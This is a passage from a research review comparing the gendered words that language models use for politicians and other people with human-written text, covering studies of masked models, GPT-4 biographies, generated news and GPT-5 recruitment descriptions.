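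### Political values in Czech models

The politicians experiment counted words about belief but did not test which beliefs the models associate with women and which with men. In *How Gender Interacts with Political Values*, Al Ali and Libovický (2024) tested this on six masked language models that handle Czech, three of them multilingual, and found no systematic difference between women and men.

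The researchers used sentences of the form "She said that she agrees that ..." or "He said that he agrees that ...", followed by a political opinion. In Czech, the two versions differ only in the verb for "said", which has a feminine and a masculine form. The researchers hid the word for "agrees" and compared the probabilities of "agrees" and "disagrees" in its place.

The raw probabilities were misleading because a sentence that made "agrees" likely tended to make "disagrees" likely too. Al Ali and Libovický therefore measured the usual relationship between the two probabilities on 100 non-political statements. They then scored each political statement by how far its probabilities departed from that relationship, on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree).

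The 34 political statements came from a survey of 2,315 people and covered four values: anti-authoritarianism, cultural liberalism, economic equity and tribalism. In the survey, men scored 3.8 on anti-authoritarianism and women 3.3. In five of the six models, feminine and masculine sentences differed by no more than 0.2 on any of the four values.

The exception was FERNET News, which was trained on Czech news. It scored 3.8 for women and 3.1 for men on economic equity, although women and men in the survey gave the same average answer. The researchers call the model's behaviour unstable and suspect that it had too little training text, so this result is poor evidence that training on news makes models link political values with gender.

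The lack of a difference in the other models is also hard to interpret, because a model without consistent values can hardly assign different ones to women and men. These models' answers to statements about the same value were often scattered across the whole scale, and the averages ended up near the middle. Al Ali and Libovický conclude that the models had no systematic political values.

The Czech result is also compatible with the English models' use of "capitalist" and "Bolshevik" for men. Those words are on opposite sides politically, but both label a politician's beliefs. The Czech study tested which opinions the models attributed to an unnamed speaker, not how readily they described a politician by ideology.

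## Where the models' words match human-written text and where they do not

The words that masked language models produce match human-written text best on women's looks and marital status. The two differ on feelings and overall tone, and there is too little evidence to compare them on political belief or verbs. The table compares the English results from Stańczak and colleagues with the studies of human-written text. A match means only that the words lean towards the same gender, and the size of the gap may differ.

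| Part of the pattern | Models' English output | Human-written text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | More for women ("blonde", "beautiful") | More for women in books, news, Reddit and Facebook | Match |
| Marital status | More for women ("divorced", "unmarried") | More for women in books ("unmarried", "widowed"); more family coverage in most news studies | Match |
| Political belief | More for men, on a few words ("capitalist", "Bolshevik") | No count in books or news; a slight lean to men on Reddit | Untested |
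| Feeling | Negative feeling words more for men | More for women in books | Mismatch |
| Mind | Positive mind words more for men | No significant difference in books; mixed in news | Mismatch |
| Sentiment | More negative for men | Little overall difference in books and on Reddit; mixed in news | Mismatch |
| Verbs | No ranked list | Women's verbs more about the body in books | Untested |

The match on appearance has the widest support. *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling*, the book study, cites earlier research that found the same emphasis in British newspapers. But the models' words may reflect how people write about women in general more than how they write about women in politics. Marjanovic and colleagues describe a study of comments addressed to public figures, in which words about looks and sex were a strong clue that the person was a woman.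 For politicians, the best clues were words about strength and domestic life.

The match on marital status depends on fewer words, but it could plausibly come from Wikipedia. Marjanovic and colleagues also cite research that found that Wikipedia's biographies of women contain more about sex and marriage than its biographies of men.

Even the models' evidence on political belief is weaker than it first appeared. The University of Copenhagen's announcement of the preliminary results listed "militant" among the words for men. In the published scores, "militant" is only about 1.35 times as likely for a man as for a woman, compared with more than thirty times for "capitalist". In the books, the only clear label for a political belief among the top 25 adjectives of each kind is "feminist", which describes women.

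### Counting the shared words

Stańczak and colleagues published ranked lists of ten adjectives for each combination of gender and sentiment, and Hoyle and colleagues published lists of 25, so anyone can count the overlap.

Five of the models' ten positive words for women are also among the books' 25: "beautiful", "lovely", "beloved", "sweet" and "dear". For men, the only shared positive word is "mighty", although "bold" in the models' list is close in meaning to "brave" and "valiant" in the books' list.

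The overlap of five words for women is far more than chance would produce. If each team had drawn its list at random from the same 300 positive adjectives, the lists would share 0.8 words on average, and five or more about once in 2,000 tries. They would share at least one word 59% of the time, so "mighty" on its own is no evidence of a match for men. The figure of 300 is invented, but a larger pool would make the overlap for women even less likely by chance.

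The neutral lists for women share two more words, "blonde" and "female". The negative lists for women have no words in common, nor do the negative or neutral lists for men. The overlap is therefore mostly in the positive words for women. "Maternal" is the only word on the models' lists that appears on the opposite gender's list in the books.

Both teams also published deviation scores for the shared words:

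| Word | Gender | Score in books | Score in models |
|---|---|---|---|
| beautiful | women | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| lovely | women | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| sweet | women | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| beloved | women | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| dear | women | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| blonde | women | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| female | women | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| mighty | men | 2.4 | 1.4 |

Men make up 82% of the politicians, while only about two-thirds of the gendered nouns in the books are male, so a word has less room to stand out as male in the politicians data. The two studies also describe different people. For both reasons, comparing them does not show that the models exaggerate "dear" and understate "mighty".

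### Feelings, minds and tone

Adjectives about feelings are associated more with women in the books, but the negative ones are associated more with men in the models' output. Stańczak and colleagues acknowledge this difference but don't explain it.

One likely reason is that the feeling class combines very different emotions. The books' negative words for women include "unhappy", "sullen" and "discontented", which mostly describe sadness or resentment. If writers associate sadness with women and anger with men, feeling words could lean toward women in family stories and toward men in text about political conflict, even if both kinds of text link each emotion to the same gender.

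Irrelevant words in the models' lists may also contribute to the low share of feeling words for women. The ten most female-leaning negative adjectives include "women", "couple", "next", "another" and "lower", none of which describes a feeling. Such words would lower the share even if the models used emotional words freely for women. Stańczak and colleagues could check this by removing these words and repeating the test.

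The result for mind words fits a familiar stereotype, since "intelligent" was the example for men. There is only weak evidence of the same pattern in the books, where "rational" is among the top positive words for men. Recent US news coverage doesn't fit the stereotype well, because journalists in the study of the 2020 Democratic contest wrote more positively about women's competence than about men's.

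The mismatch on sentiment is easier to interpret because both studies used the same English sentiment lexicon. In the books, 30% of the most typical adjectives for men were negative, compared with 31% for women. For the base version of ALBERT, it was 39% for men and 28% for women. Neutral adjectives were more common for men in the books, but more common for women in four of the five English model families.

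The verbs are almost untested, but a few ended up on the adjective lists by accident. "Marry" is on the models' list for women and "support" is on their list for men, and in the books both are typical verbs for those same genders. "Like" is on the models' list for men but is a typical verb for women in the books. Three words are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that the comparison would be possible if the team published its ranked verbs.

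### How exclusive the words are

PMI has a different maximum for each gender, so its scores are easier to read as the share of a word's uses that describe women. Multiplying women's share of the politicians (0.178) by e raised to the word's PMI score for women gives an estimate of this share. For "blonde", which scores 1.7, the estimate is 97%.

The men's score gives a second estimate. "Blonde" scores -2.2 for men, which implies that 9% of its uses went to men and so about 91% to women. The two estimates should agree, but often they don't:

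| Word | Women's share, from the women's score | Women's share, from the men's score |
|---|---|---|
| blonde | 97% | 91% |
| fragile | 97% | 89% |
| feminine | 88% | 85% |
| beautiful | 80% | 80% |
| divorced | 80% | 93% |
| pregnant | 72% | 93% |
| Bolshevik | 0.8% | 9% |
| capitalist | 0.6% | about 0% |

"Blonde" is used almost exclusively for women on either estimate, and "capitalist" is almost never used for them. "Beautiful" is less exclusive to women, with about one use in five describing a man. But because there are many more men than women in the data, any given woman is still about 18 times as likely as any given man to be called beautiful.

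Rounding explains some of the disagreement, because the paper gives scores to only one decimal place. But eight of the 15 published pairs don't fit the formula even after allowing for rounding. Averaging across models could explain the pairs whose implied shares add up to less than 100%. Suppose one model gave a word to women 98% of the time and another did so 60% of the time. Their averaged scores would imply 77% for women and 9% for men, which adds up to 86%.

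Averaging in this way cannot give a total above 100%, yet the scores for "blonde", "fragile" and "dreadful" imply totals of 106% to 111%. The averages for women and men may cover different sets of models, for example because some models never used one of these words for a man. All these shares are therefore estimates, and small differences between words mean little.

The ceiling does not explain why 13 of the 15 most gendered adjectives are more strongly associated with women, because Stańczak and colleagues ranked adjectives by the difference between the two scores, and the base rate cancels out in that difference.

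### Words that come from names

Some of the models' words for women may be name artefacts, words that a model produces because of a name's form or fame rather than the person's gender. "Bella", "misty" and "stormy" are likely examples, since all three are also women's first names.

The prompt makes such errors likely because, in Stańczak and colleagues' English setup, the blank before the name could hold an adjective, but also another first name, a title or the end of the previous phrase. If a model suggested "Bella" as a first name and the word passed the adjective filter, the model would seem to describe a politician as "bella".

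Other words may also be there because they often come before a name. Letters begin with "dear" and a name, and "support" before a name could come from an election appeal. If "dear" is a greeting, the models and the books share four positive words for women instead of five, still many more than expected by chance.

There is good evidence that a first name can skew a language model's output toward a famous person with that name. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020), in *You are grounded!*, tested which word several models predicted after a first name. The largest version of GPT-2 gave "Trump" a probability of 71% after "Donald" and "Clinton" 81% after "Hillary". For about half of the people often in the US news, it predicted the person's surname from the first name alone. The larger XLNet, which is also in the politicians experiment, did so for 11%, rising to 41% when the prompt resembled a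 news report.

Shwartz and colleagues then had the models write 50 short passages for each name, each beginning with the name and "is a". They removed the name and trained a program to tell which of two names of the same gender a passage was about. In GPT-2's output, passages about "Donald", "Bernie", "Virginia" and "Irma" were among the easiest to recognise. The researchers attribute the results for "Virginia" and "Irma" to the US state and a hurricane. For the smaller XLNet, the most recognisable names were "Grace" and "Rose", presumably because both are also ordinary words.

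Confusion with a famous person is probably less common in the politicians experiment, because the models received full names. A model given "Donald Tusk", for example, is unlikely to describe Donald Trump. Confusion between names and ordinary words is harder to rule out, but it can't explain the main result on appearance, because "blonde" and "beautiful" are rarely first names and are strongly associated with women. Removing "bella", "misty" and "stormy" from the lists would not weaken that result.

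The same study gives a reason to distrust the results on tone. XLNet's passages were the least negative of any model Shwartz and colleagues tested, while in the politicians experiment XLNet produced the most negative adjectives. Both results could be right, because the two studies measured negativity differently. But a model's tone when it fills in a single blank evidently doesn't reliably predict its tone in longer text.

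### Who held office, and when

Another objection is that the models' words may reflect which people became politicians. The list mixes current members of parliament with people who died long ago. Men held most political offices in the past, so a word that suits an earlier period will be associated more with men even if the models describe women and men of that period identically.

"Bolshevik" is the clearest example, because it names a particular movement in early 20th-century Russia. If a model used the word only for early Soviet politicians, and 9% of them were women, the word would look strongly masculine even if the model described individuals without bias. The men's score for "Bolshevik" implies that 9% share. The women's score implies less than 1%, which is harder to explain by history alone, since women such as Alexandra Kollontai held high office under Lenin.

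Russian surnames might widen the gap. Many have a masculine and a feminine form, such as "Ivanov" and "Ivanova", and a model trained on more text about Soviet men than Soviet women could associate the masculine form with "Bolshevik". The gap would then reflect the form of the surnames as well as the history.

The objection seems weaker for "capitalist", which isn't tied to one country or movement. But older reference books often used the word as an occupation for wealthy investors, as in "the capitalist John Smith". If the models learned it from such biographies, it reflects a man's business and when he lived more than his political beliefs.

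The objection applies to women's words as well. Women on the list probably entered politics more recently than men on average, and divorce has become more common and easier to mention in print. "Divorced" could therefore be associated with women partly because it is associated with recent politicians. It is much less clear how history would explain "blonde" or "fragile".

### How far the researchers' replies go

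Stańczak and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They write that the models' words may reflect how people see particular politicians, and how much people discuss them, instead of a wider gender bias. They add that names often indicate country and ethnic background, which could introduce racial bias. They reply that the results are likely to capture general trends in aggregate.

Random errors, such as a few wrong genders in Wikidata or one politician with an unusual reputation, will hardly affect an average over 250,000 people. But averaging does not remove errors that affect one gender more than the other. If women's first names are also ordinary words more often than men's are, or if the men on the list are older, adding more politicians makes the result more precise but leaves it distorted.

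The team's checks by nationality, fame and date of birth answer doubts about tone better than doubts about vocabulary, the experiment's best-known result, because the detailed results cover only tone. For example, if "Bolshevik" is associated with men only because of history, it should nearly vanish from the words for younger politicians. But that could happen without changing the tone for that group, so the tone results might not reveal it.

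A more direct test would match each woman with a man from the same country, decade and level of office, and rank the words again. This would remove much of the historical difference. Moving the blank to the other side of the name would help identify artefacts such as "bella".

### The missing comparison

Stańczak and colleagues did not score news stories about the same politicians, so one cannot tell from their experiment whether the models' gender gaps are larger or smaller than those in news.

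The Reddit study comes closest to a matched collection. It also took its politicians from Wikidata, and 81% of those commenters mentioned were men, almost the same share as in the English experiment, so the highest possible scores for women are similar. The Reddit score of 1.26 for "brunette" implies that about two-thirds of the politicians commenters called "brunette" were women, while more than 90% of the models' uses of "blonde" were for women.

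The counting rules may explain this apparent amplification. The Reddit study's cut-off for rare words removed any word that commenters used only for women. Its entity-based scores cover all the comments about a politician, while the models produced a fixed number of words for every name. The comparison also involves two different words, "brunette" and "blonde".

Researchers could make a proper comparison for BERT by scoring the adjectives that describe the listed politicians on Wikipedia, which is public and makes up a large part of BERT's training text. Thaler and colleagues have already done something similar for occupations, so the main obstacle is finding each politician in the text and linking adjectives to the right person.

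## What chat models write when they produce whole texts

No published study appears to have repeated the politicians experiment by having chat models write whole texts about women and men in office and counting the adjectives. The nearest studies either measure something else about well-known people, such as which form of their name a model uses, or count descriptors for people who aren't politicians. They provide only indirect evidence, and their results don't all agree. The newest versions named in these studies are GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, both from 2025, so the results don't cover the leading models of late 2026.

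### Biographies of named people

The closest thing to a direct test is De Cesare's (2026) *Gender biases in GPT-4 short biographies*. In January 2024, De Cesare had GPT-4 write short biographies of 140 eminent Italian and French people, half of them women, from the arts, science, entertainment, sport, politics and other fields. The prompt, written in Italian or French, named the person and asked for a biography. De Cesare used it three times per person, which produced 420 texts.

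De Cesare counted the forms of each person's name rather than adjectives, and did the same in the Wikipedia articles about the same people. The counts imply these shares:

| Form of name | Wikipedia, women | Wikipedia, men | GPT-4, women | GPT-4, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full name | 61% | 27% | 51% | 32% |
| Surname only | 26% | 69% | 42% | 66% |
| First name only | 13% | 4% | 7% | 2% |

GPT-4's biographies use the surname alone more often for men than for women, as do Wikipedia and the Reddit comments about politicians. The gap is smaller in GPT-4's biographies, where the surname-only share is 25 percentage points higher for men, than in Wikipedia, where it is 43 points higher.

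De Cesare nevertheless concludes that GPT-4 amplifies existing biases in some respects, mainly because it never produced a biography for six of the 70 women, though it did for every man. It replied that it had no information about the six women, although all of them have Wikipedia articles. Five of the six were engineers or chemists.

The missing women may have been less famous than the men. De Cesare did not balance the women and men by profession. The Wikipedia articles mention the men 4,932 times and the women 1,790 times, so GPT-4 had probably learned from more text about the men.

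First names were more common for women and appeared in different places. In men's biographies, they tended to appear in passages about childhood or family, such as a sentence on the singer Adriano Celentano's marriage, while in women's biographies they also appeared in passages about careers. The neurologist Rita Levi-Montalcini, for example, is "Rita" when she graduates in medicine and sets up a laboratory at home. GPT-4 also called two former government ministers, Simone Veil and Rosy Bindi, by their first names.

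Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia, would allow a much larger test, but researchers have mostly compared its political slant with Wikipedia's. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) compared the slant of 1,394 pairs of articles. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) counted the sentences in each article's opening section that praise the subject and those that focus on disputes. The US politicians it covers include Lauren Boebert and Kristi Noem, but it groups politicians by party rather than gender.

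A count of adjectives in Grokipedia would need careful interpretation. Earlier research cited in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* describes Grokipedia as a derivative of Wikipedia, so a gendered word in a Grokipedia article may come from a Wikipedia editor rather than the model. The passages where the two encyclopedias differ would be the most informative about the model's own wording.

### News stories written from real headlines

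Several studies have compared journalists' news stories with versions that models wrote from the same headline or summary. For *Bias of AI-Generated Content* (2023), Fang, Che and colleagues collected 8,629 articles that *The New York Times* and Reuters published between December 2022 and April 2023. They gave the headlines to seven models, ranging from Grover and GPT-2, both from 2019, to ChatGPT and LLaMA-7B, which were then new.

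For each story, the researchers counted the words specific to women or to men and calculated the share that were specific to women. They also scored the tone of sentences about women.

| Model | Average change in women's share, up or down | Stories with a lower share than the original | Stories more negative about women than the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 32 points | 69% | 51% |
| Grover | 24 points | 74% | 43% |
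| LLaMA-7B | 23 points | 62% | 49% |
| Cohere | 20 points | 59% | 46% |
| GPT-3 (smaller) | 19 points | 56% | 40% |
| GPT-3 (larger) | 17 points | 56% | 42% |
| ChatGPT | 15 points | 57% | 40% |

ChatGPT's stories were the closest to the originals in women's share of gendered words. Fang and colleagues attribute this partly to its training on human feedback, because the larger GPT-3 model, which is the same size as ChatGPT, did slightly worse. ChatGPT's average change of 15 points is still large, but it doesn't distinguish stories with too many words about women from those with too few.

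In a high proportion of stories, all seven models used a lower share of words specific to women than the original did, which Fang and colleagues take as evidence of bias against women. But they counted only stories whose original contained at least one such word. In the stories they left out, the share started at zero and could only have risen. Even an unbiased model would therefore probably show a lower share in more than half of the stories counted. Comparing the models is more informative, and ChatGPT did much better than Grover.

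The claim that women's share fell by 24.5 percentage points in ChatGPT's stories has a similar problem, because that average includes only the stories in which their share fell.

The results on tone and topic give little sign that women fared worse in ChatGPT's stories than in the originals. Only 40% of its stories were more negative about women. The share of a story's gendered topics that the researchers associated with women fell in only 26% of them. But on topics, ChatGPT differed from the originals by an average of 25 points, compared with 24 for the larger GPT-3, so human feedback did not bring every measure closer to the journalists' text.

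The finding on tone may be unrelated to gender, because generated news can be more cheerful in general. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues found more joy and less fear and disgust in news written by models than in news written by journalists. They tested six models on *New York Times* articles published after the models' release, so the originals could not have been in their training data. Each model continued an article from its headline and the first three words of its opening paragraph.

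This study measured "sexist bias" as the ratio of masculine to feminine pronouns and found that most models magnified it. The journalists used 1.71 masculine pronouns for every feminine one, while the four LLaMA models used between 1.86 and 1.89, Mistral used 1.74 and Falcon used 1.64. The differences look smaller as shares, with masculine pronouns making up 63% of the journalists' gendered pronouns and 65% of the most extreme model's. The paper describes the LLaMA ratios as 14% to 17% higher than the human one, but the ratios it reports differ by only 9% to 11%.

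Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues add that the models may have used "he" more often for people in general, which would raise the ratio even if the news texts mentioned no more men.

All six models in the study were base models from 2023, so their pronoun use is poor evidence about chat models. The study also found that the models used substantially fewer adjectives than the journalists did, which left fewer opportunities to describe a minister as "blonde".

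Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024), in *Quantifying Generative Media Bias*, come closer to isolating the effect of instruction training because they tested both base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Mistral and Llama 2. They gave these six models and three others, including GPT-4, summaries of 2,100 news articles. Each model wrote every story three times, as ordinary news, left-wing news and right-wing news, for a total of 56,700 texts. Other models then rated how far left or right each text was compared with the journalist's version.

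The base models stayed fairly close to the originals and did not respond consistently to the requested slant. Most of the instruction-tuned models moved left even when the prompt asked for ordinary news, and GPT-4 moved furthest. The tuned version of Gemma was an exception and showed little slant under any prompt.

None of this concerns gender, but it shows that instruction training can give a model's news writing a slant that the base model largely lacks, so it is risky to infer how chat models behave from how base models do. The corpus is public and includes 300 articles on politics, each with generated versions from all nine models. Counting the adjectives used for women and men in those articles would be a fairly easy first test, though 300 articles may be too few to say much about individual words.

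### Adjectives for job candidates

The most recent of these studies to count a chat model's adjectives is about job seekers. In *Gender bias and propagation of stereotypes in GenAI-assisted recruitment*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 on the ChatGPT website in August and September 2025. They invented 24 Italian graduates under 35, half of them women, with fields and levels of experience balanced by gender. They asked GPT-5 three times to suggest a job and three adjectives for each graduate, which gave 108 adjectives for women and 108 for men.

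| Group of adjectives | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Relational and emotional ("empathetic", "supportive") | 27 | 11 |
| Leadership and influence ("persuasive", "ambitious") | 13 | 25 |
| Practical and reliable ("determined", "responsible") | 21 | 37 |

GPT-5 used different adjectives to describe women and men, and the difference was statistically significant. The jobs it suggested to them were broadly similar, with no statistically significant difference.

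These numbers are small. The test also treats every adjective as independent, although nine came from each invented person. The researchers devised the groups after seeing the adjectives. Still, the result fits the study of persuasive text mentioned at the start, in which GPT-5 used warmer language for women.

In another experiment, the team gave 114 real job advertisements to GPT-5 and asked it to describe the ideal candidate for each, including the candidate's gender. It described 81 men and 33 women. All the candidates for human resources jobs were women, and all those for technical and manufacturing jobs were men.

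GPT-5 was also asked to produce a portrait of each candidate and describe their clothes. In the portraits, 26 of the 33 women were smiling, compared with 22 of the 81 men. GPT-5 used words such as "chic" and "stylish" for women's clothes and "corporate" and "functional" for men's. So it described women's and men's looks differently when the prompt asked about looks, although appearance was not a prominent theme in its adjectives for the job seekers.

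Ullasci and colleagues conclude that models like GPT-5 amplify the biases in their training data. Their experiments don't test this, because they didn't compare GPT-5's output with its training text or with profiles written by people.

An older version of ChatGPT used some words about looks even in reference letters. *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (2023) found that the adjectives most typical of ChatGPT's letters for women included "warm", "emotional" and "stunning", while those for men included "respectful" and "reputable". "Beauty" was among the most typical nouns for women. But the lists also include "actor" and "actress", so at least some of the letters were about performers, and a writer might mention a performer's looks more readily than a politician's.

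A 2026 study by Alexandra Wölfle and Desiree Schmuck in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports* found larger stereotypical differences between women and men in content from ChatGPT models than in human-generated content. The study assessed how warm and how competent women and men appear in ratings, stories and images. Lee, who summarises the study in *Are Bots More Biased Than Humans?*, gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how much larger the differences were, or whether they were equally large for warmth and competence.

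Psychologists often use these two dimensions to study stereotypes of social groups. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) applied them to sexual and gender minorities, whom most of this research leaves out, and again found stereotyped descriptions in generated text.

### More women in some stories, almost none in others

Some chat models write about women more often than expected. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, had ten prominent models tell stories about people in various occupations, and found that female characters were overrepresented across those occupations. They think instruction training is the likely cause. The OLMo results on occupations, where further training reversed a lean towards men, are consistent with this.

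ChatGPT's stories may have overshot in a similar way. According to *Neutrality Bites* (2026), Spillner found that the stories put too many women in fields that people associate with women, and in some that people associate with men. The paper suggests that the excess in the fields associated with men may reflect efforts to avoid bias.

*More of the Same* (2025) analysed biographies and personas that models generated for different occupations from prompts that didn't specify a gender. Women appeared often, but the models' word choices for women and men still differed significantly, so counting how often women appear isn't enough to show whether a model describes them as it describes men.

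The surplus of women also depends heavily on the prompt. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) found that stories leaned strongly towards men when the prompt gave no information about the character, and that adding stereotyped traits changed the balance.

Animal stories are an extreme case. *Neutrality Bites* found that only about 2% of the animal characters in generated stories were female. ScienceAlert reports that 65% of the characters from GPT-5.1 and 63% of those from Google's Gemini were male. Anthropic's Claude had the highest share of female characters, at 4%. People given the same prompts wrote about female animals more often.

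Most of the other animals presumably had no stated gender. Finkley, one of the researchers, argues that the models' neutrality erased female characters and every other identity that wasn't masculine.

These studies concern invented characters, whose gender the model is free to choose. We can infer little from them about how a model would profile a particular senator, whose gender is already fixed. They are more relevant to open requests, such as a story about an unnamed prime minister.

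### Small gaps that a prompt can widen

Other studies find hardly any difference between women and men. *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude and a model called Nemo write short German texts about fictional people. A program scored the texts for toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language, on a scale from 0 to 1. Every model averaged 0.03 or 0.04, and its rounded averages for women and men were the same. GPT-4o's difference was statistically significant but tiny.

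Low toxicity is an easy standard to meet, however, because a stereotyped description can be perfectly polite.

*Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) used a more demanding measure. A language model wrote essays based on biographies of women and men, and a program calculated the share of sentences in each essay that were agentic, roughly meaning that they present the person as someone who acts and achieves things. With a neutral prompt and 400 essays for each gender, the share was 61.0% for men and 59.1% for women. The spread of scores implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 points in women's favour to 4.2 points in men's, so the true gap could be zero and is unlikely to be large.

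A deliberately biased prompt lowered the share of agentic sentences to 28.8% for women and raised it slightly to 63.1% for men. The gap came almost entirely from the drop for women.

Fang and colleagues ran a similar test, telling seven models to write as a journalist who believes in androcentrism, a worldview centred on men. Only ChatGPT ever declined, but when it complied, its articles were considerably more biased than those of the other models.

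Both experiments suggest that a model that is even-handed by default can still write very slanted text. This limits what tests with neutral prompts can show about political writing, because people who want political text often ask for a slant. For example, a campaign worker who requests an attack on an opponent may include a stereotype in the prompt.

### Guessing gender from speeches

Yang and colleagues found that models often mistook women for men when guessing the gender of speakers in the European Parliament. *ParlAI Vote* (2025) looked for the causes of GPT-4o's errors on this task. GPT-4o explained each guess.

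When GPT-4o misidentified a speaker's gender, it often attributed speeches about economic regulation, migration or geopolitics to men and speeches about human rights or women's rights to women. It also relied on tone and style. In all 33 errors linked to the keyword "women's rights", GPT-4o took a man for a woman. In all eight errors linked to "gender-mainstreaming", which means considering gender in every area of policy, it took a woman for a man. GPT-4o therefore did not link every mention of gender to women.

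*ParlAI Vote* attributes these errors to stereotypes that the model learned from its training text. Some of the errors may instead come from reasonable guesses. If women give most speeches on women's rights, guessing "woman" will usually be correct, and a list of errors leaves out the correct guesses.

The explanations may also be unreliable evidence of how GPT-4o reached its answers. Yang and colleagues cite Kotek and colleagues, who found that models' justifications for stereotyped answers often contained faulty reasoning.

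The experiment doesn't show that GPT-4o would cover different topics when writing about women and men. If the model did, its profile of a woman finance minister might cover the budget less and social policy more. The older name experiment's method wouldn't detect this difference, because no individual adjective would reveal it.

### How training could remove "blonde" but not "warm"

Suppose a rater in the last stage of instruction training chooses between two profiles of a finance minister, one of which calls her "blonde". The rater can see that the word is out of place without reading anything about a male minister. If raters mark down such answers often enough, the model becomes less likely to use the word.

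The word "warm" is much harder to catch this way. A rater looking at one profile has no reason to object to a minister being called warm. The problem shows only when someone compares many profiles and finds the word more often in those of women. In GPT-5's descriptions of job seekers, relational and emotional words made up 25% of the adjectives for women and 10% of those for men, but no single description would have looked sexist. Differences in competence or topic can go unnoticed for the same reason.

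Overcorrection is equally hard to see in a single comparison. A rater may reasonably prefer a story with a woman engineer to one with a man, perhaps because it seems fresher or more inclusive. If many raters do the same, the model may make most of its engineers women, although no rater chose that outcome.

In De Cesare's biographies, an obvious gender marker faded faster than a subtle one. Italian writers sometimes put the feminine article before a woman's surname, as in "la Meloni" for Giorgia Meloni, but writers who pay attention to gender tend to avoid this. The form accounted for 18% of the mentions of Italian women in the Wikipedia articles and only 3% in GPT-4's texts. The gap between how often Italian women and men were referred to by surname alone also narrowed, but it was still 21 percentage points in GPT-4's texts.

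This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because GPT-4 learned from much more than Wikipedia and its makers have not disclosed what else it learned from. The type of text may matter as much as the training. The masked models had to supply adjectives for every politician, while a chat model can fill a 400-word biography with offices, dates and elections. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model the same politicians' names and opening sentence. If "blonde" were rare in both sets of biographies, instruction training could not be the reason for its rarity.

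## What a match or a mismatch shows about its cause

In general, when a language model's descriptions of women and men match those in human text, the model probably learned them from such text, because experiments that alter a model's training text also alter its gender bias. But a match on a particular word, such as "beautiful" appearing next to women's names, can also come from who held office or from how researchers score words. Mismatches are at least as hard to interpret, since the prompt, the type of text and the later training of chat models can all affect the result.

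### What can produce a match

The best evidence that models learn gender patterns from text comes from experiments that rewrite the text they are trained on. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) used OLMo 2, whose developers have published its training text and copies of the model saved throughout training. The team asked the model whom the pronoun referred to in sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", and picked out occupations for which it did better when the pronoun matched the stereotype.

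Next, they took a stretch of the training text and, in documents that mentioned those occupations, changed the stereotypical pronouns to the opposite gender. Repeating that part of the training with the altered text reduced the bias in both model sizes they tested, for occupations associated with men and for those associated with women.

Two earlier studies had similar results. *Pythia* (2023) swapped pronouns in the last 7% or 21% of the training text, which reversed the bias of the largest model tested. *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (2020) gave BERT, one of the models in the politicians experiment, extra training on Wikipedia sentences with the genders swapped. This weakened BERT's links between gender and profession, and sometimes reversed them.

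All three studies are about occupations, so they don't show where a word like "blonde" came from. Simple counts of the training text may not show this either. In a separate test of factual knowledge, Nadkarni and colleagues removed the documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", from one stretch of training. The model still did far better than a simple guessing rule, so it must have learned partly from other text. A model could likewise learn to call a politician "blonde" from text that never mentions the politician.

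Facts about who held office can also produce a match. If most defence ministers are men, "military" will be associated more with men in both news and model output, even if neither describes a woman differently from a man in the same post. The model still learned that association from text, but its cause is who gets appointed rather than how people write about them.

A shared scoring method can create a match between unrelated texts. PMI can reach higher values for the smaller group, so any two collections with few women may seem to describe women in more distinctive words than men. A shared sentiment lexicon can have a similar effect, because it will tend to class "beautiful" as positive in both collections. But the lexicon can't explain why "beautiful" is associated more with women, because it contains no information about whom a word describes.

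Researchers can check for such artefacts by assigning the politicians' genders at random and scoring the words again. Any pattern that remains comes from the method.

### Text is not a census

People tend to write down what is unusual and leave out what they expect readers to assume, which is called reporting bias. *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling* uses it to explain some of the disagreement between its word rankings and people's ratings. Its example is "effeminate", which the books apply only to men. Presumably, writers use the word for men who don't behave as the writers expect men to, and have little reason to use it for a woman. So the word is typically used for men in books, even though being effeminate is not a typical trait of men.

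Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found that captions of online photographs stated the person's gender for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones.

For example, if 10 of 100 photographed mechanics are women, the captions would state the gender of about 7 women and 27 men. Women would then make up about 20% of the mechanics whose gender is stated, twice their true share, but only about 5% of those whose gender is not stated.

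If reporting bias also affects "divorced", a model that copied the text perfectly would give a false picture of politicians' marriages. Reporting bias can hide a stereotype too. If writers take it for granted that men in politics are ambitious, they may use "ambitious" mainly for women, which would make it look like a typical word for women.

Comparing a model's output with human-written text tests whether the model copies what people write. Comparing the output with public records tests whether it is true, and a model can pass one test but fail the other.

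### Why a match does not point to the news

News stories and the masked models' output both use more words about looks for women than for men, but the models may not have learned this from the news. Only four of the 11 English models in the politicians experiment were trained on a dedicated news collection, and those four were also trained on Wikipedia, books and web pages. The published adjective scores combine all 11 models, so they can't show whether those four differ from the rest.

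The match on words about looks is also weak evidence of where the models got the pattern, because every kind of human-written text compared so far shares it. Words about profession would be better evidence, since news and Reddit differ on them, but the politicians experiment has no separate count of them.

Training two copies of a model, one with news and one without, would be a stronger test. The copy trained without news would need other text instead, so that both learned from the same amount.

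### Measuring amplification

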